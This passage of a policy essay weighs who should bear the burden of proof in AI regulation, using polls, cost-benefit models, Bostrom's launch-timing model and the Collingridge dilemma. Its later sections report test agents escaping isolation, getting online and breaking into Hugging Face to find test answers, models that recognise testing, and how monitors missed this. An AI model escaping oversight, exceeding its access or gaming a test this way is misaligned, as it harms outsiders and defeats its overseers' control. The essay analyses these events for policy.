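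The test might be applied to how capable the AI models on public sale should be. Someone who opposes selling a more capable model should say whether it would be good to withdraw today's best models and leave the public with those of 2023. If they oppose that too, they have to explain what is special about the level companies happen to have reached this year.

They could have a good explanation. People have used today's models and found some of their faults, but nobody outside the company has used the next one. One change may also be easier to undo than the other. A company can put a withdrawn model back on sale, but it can't undo an epidemic that a new model helped to start. These reasons pass the test. They also show that a sound conservative argument needs evidence that the present is safer or that the change would be hard to reverse, not just the claim that we have always managed without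 it.

The answer may be different if the test concerns the pace of development. Someone who thinks companies should slow down, and who would welcome a slower pace even if it came about by accident, isn't defending the present pace, so status quo bias can't explain their view. That bias might affect someone who thinks both a slower and a faster pace would be harmful.

### Public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Governments would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories,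 including Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

This goes further than requiring developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, because it would stop companies from building the system at all. Under the second condition, the public could also refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it would be safe.

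At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reported that 64 per cent of US adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives separate figures for these two views and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

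The survey company Verasight (2026) asked about government power over AI releases. In a 2026 poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Reuters and Ipsos asked about slowing AI down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards. The news site El Balad reported Quinnipiac's more detailed question about pace.

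| Poll | Sponsor and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | The institute; 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controllable |
| Same poll | Same sample | Whether and when to develop "expert-level" AI | 17% never; 40% only once proven safe and controllable |
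| Verasight, June 2026 | The company; 1,690 US adults | Whether the federal government should have authority to block the release of any AI system deemed risky | 81% in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Reuters and Ipsos; 1,277 US adults, online | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good; 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | The university; Americans | How fast to develop powerful AI | 30% pause until its safety can be assessed; 47% slow down for that purpose; 14% keep the current pace; 5% go faster |

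Americans clearly want more caution, but it is less clear that most of them want a rule that developers must show safety first. In the institute's poll, only 34 per cent wanted to wait until superhuman AI is confirmed to be safe. Another 30 per cent said "never", and proof of safety would presumably not change their minds. Fortune combined the two groups when it wrote that 64 per cent wanted superintelligence held back until it was provably safe. That overstates support for the rule, though everyone in both groups opposes building superintelligence now.

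The wording matters in the other polls too. A government that blocks systems "deemed risky" might be applying a show-harm rule, since someone first has to find the risk. Pausing until safety "can be assessed" demands less than pausing until someone proves it. Far more people in the Quinnipiac poll chose to slow down than to pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported a preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

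The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the policy it asked about, and it gave people short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before they answered, so its exact figures call for some caution. The organisations behind the 2026 polls do not run the same campaign, and they found a similar mood, although they asked different questions.

People often support caution until they hear what they would have to give up for it. According to El Balad, 81 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading the AI race, while 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. Both answers can be sincere, but a government might have to choose between them. The polls in the table also don't specify a standard of proof. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might mean as safe as a new medicine or free of all danger.

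The public can judge how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, though even a perfect poll could not show that a model is safe. The acceptable chance of harm depends on how the two mistakes compare, as in the earlier arithmetic. Experts can estimate the chance of harm, but they have no special authority to decide which mistake is worse, or by how much. If most people want to avoid a harmful release much more than they want new AI products, a government has a good reason to demand more from developers.

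Majority agreement is not the same as consent from each person at risk. Van de Poel rejects individual consent for new technology, partly because it would let one person veto something that benefits everyone else. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist yet. He instead asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, with protections for vulnerable people because a majority might sacrifice them. A poll can't replace that approval, because respondents don't have to hear the other side or live with a particular decision. An American majority also can't consent for people in other countries, who could catch an engineered virus too.

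The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence sensibly leave scientists to judge safety and the public to decide whether it wants the technology. But a few determined scientists could deny that the scientific consensus was broad enough, and the 30 per cent who never want superhuman AI could deny that public support was. The statement does not specify who would have to decide how many scientists and voters are enough.

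## Deciding by costs and benefits, with no fixed burden

Many economists would decide each case by comparing expected costs, as in the earlier threshold example, rather than permanently assign the burden of proof to one side. On this view, a fixed burden is at best a shortcut that saves officials from repeating the calculation. It leads to bad decisions when the stakes differ from those its makers had in mind.

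In Kaplow's medical example, a sensible doctor decides whether to operate by asking how likely the disease is, how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one. Kaplow calls courtroom rules "confused, indeed absurd" as guides to treatment. They would have the doctor operate whenever a patient is more likely than not to be ill, or leave ten sick patients untreated rather than operate on one healthy one. Kaplow thinks that decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant, call for the doctor's reasoning.

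### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a regulator tests AI models before release and has to decide which results are bad enough to block one. A slightly stricter test stops a few more harmful models and a few more safe ones. In Kaplow's analysis, the gain from the stricter test depends on three things: how many harmful models developers submit, how often a harmful model produces a borderline result, and how much society saves by blocking it. The loss depends on the same three things for safe models. The regulator should keep making the test stricter until the gain and the loss are equal. A result is therefore just bad enough to block a model when

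(chance of the result from a harmful model) ÷ (chance of it from a safe model) = (number of safe models × benefit of each) ÷ (number of harmful models × net harm of each).

Imagine that 10 of every 100 models are harmful, and that each safe model brings a benefit of 1.

| Net harm of a harmful model | Ratio at the threshold | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Block only if the result is at least 9 times as likely from a harmful model |
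| 9 | 1 | Block if the result points towards harm at all |
| 99 | 1/11 | Release only if the result is more than 11 times as likely from a safe model |

The critics need strong evidence in the top row and the developer needs it in the bottom row, though the two rows differ only in the size of the harm. The more-likely-than-not standard of civil courts doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be, so it would require a ratio of 9 in every row.

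The threshold also affects which models developers build. If the regulator blocks models on weak evidence, some companies will not develop safe ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. If it rarely blocks any, companies have less reason to drop dangerous projects. As an example of chilling, Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after more companies faced possible liability for them. A regulator that counted only the safe products it had blocked would miss those that companies never developed.

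### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between release and no release, but a regulator can often wait and decide later. In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently the French economist Claude Henry, showed why being able to wait matters when a step is irreversible. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a government that preserves wild land can still build on it later, but one that builds cannot bring the wilderness back if people come to value it more. If better information is on its way, preserving the land has extra value, because the government can use the information only if it has not built yet. Economists call this option value, or more strictly quasi-option value.

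The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Say that a model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two years. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a flaw, which would do damage worth 70 in the second year if people were still using the model. Laboratory research will show whether the flaw exists by the end of the first year. The developer wants to publish the model's weights, after which nobody could withdraw it.

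Releasing the model now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6 on average. Never releasing it is worth 0, so a regulator who considered only those two options would allow the release. But a regulator who waits a year can release the model only if it turns out to be safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is better even though it gives up a year of benefits. The regulator doesn't need to be risk-averse to prefer waiting, because the comparison uses only averages.

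This result depends on two assumptions, that the release is irreversible and that the regulator can learn whether the model is flawed without releasing it. The table shows the effect of changing each one. If the developer can withdraw a flawed model after the first year, releasing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. If only real use can reveal the flaw, the regulator learns nothing by waiting a year. A release in the second year would then be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so after waiting, the regulator would do best never to release the model.

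| Can the developer withdraw the model? | What reveals the flaw? | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Research | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| No | Use | 6 | 0 | Release |
| Yes | Research | 18 | 8 | Release |
| Yes | Use | 18 | 0 | Release |

If the possible damage is 120 instead of 70, the second row changes too. An irreversible release is then worth −4, and holding the model back is better whether or not anyone learns anything.

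### Slow adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology might prove disastrous, and some sectors using it would then be unable to go back. One of their examples is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

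Every year without a disaster is evidence that there will not be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability that the technology is the disastrous kind and, if it is, expect the disaster after 20 years on average. With these figures, that probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

A planner who cares only about average results should let a sector adopt the new technology when

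N − O > p × a × s × [O/(d − g) + (D − N)/(d − G)].

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, p is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, a is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is, and s is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The brackets contain what a stuck sector permanently loses, which is the old technology's output and the amount by which the yearly damage, D, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate, d, gives less weight to losses further in the future, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

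In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so adoption brings no immediate gain and no sector should switch yet. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as the new technology's productivity lead grows and p falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

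A more capable technology should spread more slowly if the damage from its misuse would exceed what it produces, because that damage grows with its capability. In the most dangerous sector, where the damage would be five times output, using the technology for one more year at the start carries an expected loss of about 1.7 years' output at the lower growth rate and about 10 years' output at the higher one. Faster growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. Where the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

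Companies in this model adopt too early because they count only the damage they will have to pay for themselves. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax on the technology would slow every sector but could not change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do most harm. Other sectors would have permission by default, so a shop could use a chatbot while an electricity grid would have to wait.

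### Harms that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best policy depends heavily on this assumption. If regulators learn about harms from real-world use, it is generally best to speed up adoption, because society then gets the benefits and discovers the harms sooner. Gans thinks many AI harms can be learned about this way. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists his examples: the costs of misinformation, disruption to education, and whether AI will replace workers.

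The case for speed is stronger if people can reverse the adoption, and the two-year example shows why. Let b be the yearly benefit, p the chance of a flaw and h the damage. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now is worth

b + (1 − p) × b,

while waiting without learning anything is worth b − p × h or nothing, whichever is greater. Releasing now is better however large h is, because h does not appear in its value at all. But this is only because the example assumes that the flaw becomes known before it does any damage. A regulator could reasonably assume that about a chatbot that gives students wrong answers, but not about a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

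When a release is irreversible and a flaw shows up only in use, a small trial can be better than either a full release or waiting. Suppose the developer gives the model to a tenth of its users in the first year, with a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the possible damage. If the model is safe, everyone gets it in the second year. On average this is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − 7) = 7.8, compared with 6 for a full release and 0 for waiting. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. But a trial with a few hundred users can't reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as any fall in wages when every employer has the same software.

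Gans can therefore be right about some dangers, and Acemoglu and Lensman about others. A regulator learns something by waiting for laboratory tests of whether an AI model helps novices grow a virus, but researchers can't test in a laboratory how a million companies will reorganise their staff. A regulator that uses either economic model has to ask, for each danger, where the information will come from.

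### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies cost-benefit reasoning to the most extreme case, superintelligence. He argues that going without it is not safe, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore prefers to compare developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, where not playing is safe. He considers only people alive now, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing.

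His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent.

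In reality people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's second model assumes that research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying of other causes. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m − n)/(m + r),

where m is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), n is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r measures how fast research reduces the risk.

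Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 50 per cent, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19 per cent, which takes 9.4 years. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a point and the loss is still 1.25 points, so under the model it is better to launch immediately, with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly waiting would reduce it, which neither a show-harm rule nor a show-safety rule takes into account unless someone adds it.

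Bostrom then tries different ways of valuing future life. In one version he discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, because people may care less about the distant future. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In another version he also makes life after the launch twice as good as life now. In a third he adds diminishing returns, so that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table gives the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

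| Yearly reduction in risk | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Discounting, and life twice as good | Discounting, life twice as good, and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

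In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and slows down again once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system is ready and then pausing before general use, often for some months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch after reassuring results and wait after worrying ones, rather than to set a date in advance. The tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 in one of his scenarios and shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another.

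Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. A badly run pause, for instance, could move the work to less careful developers or become permanent. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless takes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Whose guesses and whose lives

The most obvious weakness of these calculations is that their inputs are guesses. In the top row of the table, the advice changes from "never launch" to "launch now" if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, and nobody can measure that in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20 per cent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Their result is also sensitive to the discount rate. At the higher growth rate, raising the discount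 rate from 4 to 5 per cent would cut the expected loss from a year's use in the most dangerous sector from 10 years' output to about 1.8.

Varying the guesses can still show which of them matter. If research halves the risk of superintelligence every year, the best wait is between three and four years in all four versions of Bostrom's model. People who accept the rest of the model could then try to find out how fast safety research is going instead of arguing about how good life would be afterwards. But a range of guesses is only useful if it includes the truth, and all four versions assume that a successful launch would give people about 1,400 more years of life.

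Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives them. Kaplow leaves distribution out of his analysis. Bostrom notes that x, the chance that a launch kills everyone in his simplest model, could instead stand for the share of humanity it kills. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years of life each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think that a good reason to launch. Hansson tries to rule out such trade-offs with a right not to be exposed to risk.

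People who face the same risk don't all have the same reasons to take it. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 5 years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death below 80 per cent, but for a child with 70 years left the limit is 22 per cent. Bostrom discusses this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time left.

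The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not count future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they do count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The most important input may therefore be a moral judgement about whose lives to include, which data cannot settle. In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit added that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question at a time.

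A decision-maker with a stake in the answer can also choose the numbers. The head of an AI company who wants to launch can pick a high value for life afterwards and a low estimate of the risk, and both will look reasonable. Personal interests can distort the decision even when the numbers are chosen honestly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. A fixed rule gives such people less room to decide in their own favour, just as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour still applies to a driver in a hurry who has convinced himself that 50 is safe on an empty street.

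Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that whoever set the limit at 30 also had to guess, and that a fixed burden of proof rests on similar unstated guesses. As the earlier arithmetic showed, any threshold implies a view of how bad each mistake is, and a fixed burden also implies a view of learning and reversibility. In the two-year example, a regulator who always released a model unless someone had shown harm would choose correctly in three of the four cases, and one who always waited for proof of safety would choose correctly in one. If the possible damage is 120 instead of 70, each regulator would choose correctly in two. Anyone who defends either rule for every case assumes that most cases resemble the ones where it works, whether or not they have estimated how many do.

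This reply is a convincing criticism of the view that a fixed burden avoids guesswork. It does not answer the worry about self-interest, but a government could partly address that worry by separating the calculation from the individual decision. Kaplow's method allows a different threshold for each class of cases a regulator can distinguish. Officials with no stake in any particular model could publish their estimates and set one threshold for customer-support chatbots, a stricter one for models that give advanced help with biology, and a still stricter one for releasing such a model's weights. A company that disagreed could challenge the estimates in public, preferably before it knew how its own model had done in the tests.

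## Whether harm can be shown while stopping is still possible

Even a carefully set threshold is useful only if the evidence reaches officials while they can still act on it. This matters most under a show-harm rule, because the technology spreads while its critics gather evidence. Their proof will come too late if people can no longer do without the technology or if the damage is permanent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

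A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, nobody could yet have shown what cars would do to cities, and a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with them was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

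The same could happen with AI. Suppose a tutoring system gradually weakens pupils' ability to write. It might take three years for exam results to show the decline, two more for researchers to rule out other causes, and another two for a government to act. By then, schools may have built their timetables around the system and lost the teachers who could have replaced it.

Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough to solve the problem, so he concentrated on keeping technology easy to control. He advised decision-makers to assume that they may be wrong, and to prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily. He also advised them to keep alternatives available and to continue looking for errors after the decision. A city that buys an AI system to process benefit claims could follow this advice by signing a one-year contract and keeping some staff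 who can do the work by hand.

His advice leaves open which side bears the burden of proof, but it makes a rule that harm must be shown before stopping much easier to defend for technologies that people can correct. It also gives anyone who wants to take an irreversible step something extra to justify.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or that do harm, and bad rules can become entrenched too. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. Collingridge's dilemma is mostly about the consequences of acting late, while the evidence dilemma is equally about the consequences of acting early and wrongly, so it doesn't by itself favour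 either burden of proof.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about AI arrives late. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. Even people whose job is to follow AI struggle with its pace. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an extra update to the previous edition of their annual report, they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up.

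In 2025, several companies had to decide whether to release new models when they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released them with additional safeguards. This was a compromise between the two burdens of proof, since the companies took precautions before harm was shown but did not wait for proof of safety.

### How much evidence to demand

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and his co-authors want governments to base AI rules on evidence and to produce more of it. In a 2024 article, he and sixteen others argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" measures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed an AI safety bill. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

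In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. They also accept much of Collingridge's point, arguing that early choices about a technology's design and regulation can shape it for a long time. They recommend that developers disclose more, that outsiders test their claims, and that governments collect reports of harm after release.

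In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that setting a high standard for evidence can prevent people from ever getting it. They compare current demands for evidence about AI with earlier ones about tobacco and global warming. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action.

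These examples show that an industry can exploit a high standard of proof. They are less helpful for deciding what standard AI's critics should meet. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so Congress had strong evidence of deaths, while the gravest dangers of AI are still forecasts. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger was real, whereas a fair test of the standard would include false alarms.

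Their example of the space shuttle Challenger is closer to AI, because the evidence looked good until the disaster. Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 39 per cent. A short run of safe releases is similarly weak evidence against a rare catastrophe.

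Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased towards what companies choose to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A rule that harm must be shown before stopping already gives developers an incentive to keep poor records, and this legal risk adds to it.

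They propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for instance by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers do it, for instance by requiring them to register powerful models, assess risks and report serious incidents. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing knowledge. A process rule therefore gives developers a burden of production, but not necessarily the burden of persuasion.

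Bommasani could accept nearly all of this, and many of his own recommendations are process rules. The remaining dispute is over what to do while the evidence is still coming in. A government that knows about every large model and receives every risk assessment may still find the results mixed, and it then needs a rule for which side loses. Casper and colleagues don't supply one. Their claim that process rules have negligible costs is also more plausible for a register than for fifteen separate requirements, although they point out that the largest developers have already promised to meet some of the most burdensome ones.

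### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about waiting for evidence of harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads like this, society will see many small failures before it depends on the technology for anything vital, and will have time to respond. They therefore favour resilience and better monitoring of AI failures over heavy restrictions.

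Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is different from reorganising a hospital around it. In evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some exposed occupations, such as writing. These findings are consistent with slow economic change. But many products in healthcare, finance and education now rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once, even if each organisation had adopted AI cautiously.

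The events of July 2026 are a harder problem for the argument. The model mainly responsible for them had no customers, because OpenAI had built it only for internal research. Slow adoption gives people time to discover harms that come from using a product, but no extra time to discover harms that a model can do to outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

### The incidents of July 2026

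OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and was supposed to have isolated them from the internet. Groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, found ways to communicate with one another and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

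| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since agents first got online |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get online without permission; an OpenAI team notices such access in late May | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call let the test continue | 32 |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes testing | 39–43 |
| 8 July | Agents get online again | 43 |
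| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 51 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public | 55–56 |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to catch and contain it. It went to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. About ten days after the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind it. If Hugging Face had needed to prove who caused the harm before anyone stopped the tests, its own evidence would not have been enough.

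The break-in at Hugging Face counts as shown harm if any injury to outsiders is enough, but not if the standard requires deaths or huge losses. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI later found that they had also entered four accounts on other services, according to Anadolu's *OpenAI says experimental AI hacked additional online accounts during security test* (2026). These companies suffered a real injury and had not agreed to take part. But Hugging Face found no sign of widespread damage to its main systems or its users' models.

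The incident is better evidence of risk. Henrys's *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* quotes the engineer Matt Suiche as saying that widely available technology could already carry out similar breaches. Even if the attack doesn't prove a new ability, it proves that models with that ability can use it against outsiders nobody told them to attack.

The risk from a finished product could be much smaller. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during such tests. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described companies' agents as having acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways". That fairly describes what happened in testing, but further evidence would be needed to show that the same models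 are as dangerous with their normal safeguards on, or that they could cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor could find some support in this incident. Their argument predicts that small failures will come in time to prevent larger ones, and this may have been such a failure. The damage was limited, OpenAI could still isolate the model and delay training new ones, and many of the remedies were ordinary security measures.

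OpenAI had signs of danger more than six weeks before the break-in. The people who noticed them in May did not make their significance clear to those handling the outage in July. In June, staff looked at an alert and decided to carry on. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

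OpenAI has since changed the default for its most serious alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to pause it if they were in doubt. The company has therefore adopted a small show-safety rule inside its own laboratory, where a mistaken pause usually wastes only some research time.

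### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could isolate the research model because it had never given anyone else a copy. Developers have different options for a hosted model, which runs on computers they control, and for published weights.

| Kind of access | Can the developer stop further use? | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, by shutting the model down | Damage the model has already done outside the company |
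| Hosted model | Yes, for all users at once | Past misuse, and disruption to people who rely on the model |
| Published weights | No | Past misuse, and future use of every copy that people keep |

Releasing even a hosted model is only partly reversible. Withdrawing the model would not recover stolen data or cure an infection, and a hospital that has built it into its work may struggle without it. If someone stole the weights, the release would become irreversible, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

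Deleting published weights from websites makes them harder for casual users to find but doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. For a dangerous model, a rule that requires proof of harm from misuse after publication therefore can't prevent further misuse.

A developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later if nothing went badly wrong. This follows Collingridge's advice and still lets people learn through use, which Gans's argument for faster adoption depends on. But users of a hosted model can't reveal everything that people could do with the weights, because the hosted model still has its safeguards. Before publication, testers would have to retrain copies for harmful purposes and see what those copies could do.

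Withholding weights has drawbacks too. Researchers and small companies use open weights to build things they could not otherwise afford, and open models can help with defence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the July attack with the help of a Chinese open-weight model. One way to allow for this is to ask how much danger a new release adds beyond what existing models already allow. But small additions accumulate. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent, no single one would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent.

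Open-weight models also limit how long a warning remains useful. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best ones are less than a year behind the best closed models. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, governments may have only months to act before someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Companies could publish how long they took to notice each incident, stop it and tell the people affected. In July the agents did much of the damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI opened the investigation that uncovered the intrusion eight days after it began. A 30-minute response would have been fast enough if an alert had gone off and the staff had recognised it as serious.

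Known incidents alone would make detection look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed. Techlusive's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent escapes while probing Hugging Face security breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered further escapes from its test environments only when it reviewed its models' earlier activity, though none of those agents seems to have left the company's network. Anthropic had a monitoring system that could have caught its own models entering three companies' systems, but nobody had switched it on because of a misunderstanding with a partner. To help fill this gap, a company could stage harmless imitations of an escape without warning its security staff, then publish how many they caught and how quickly. If the staff caught nearly all the imitations within minutes, it would be more reasonable to rely on stopping that kind of harm after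 it begins.

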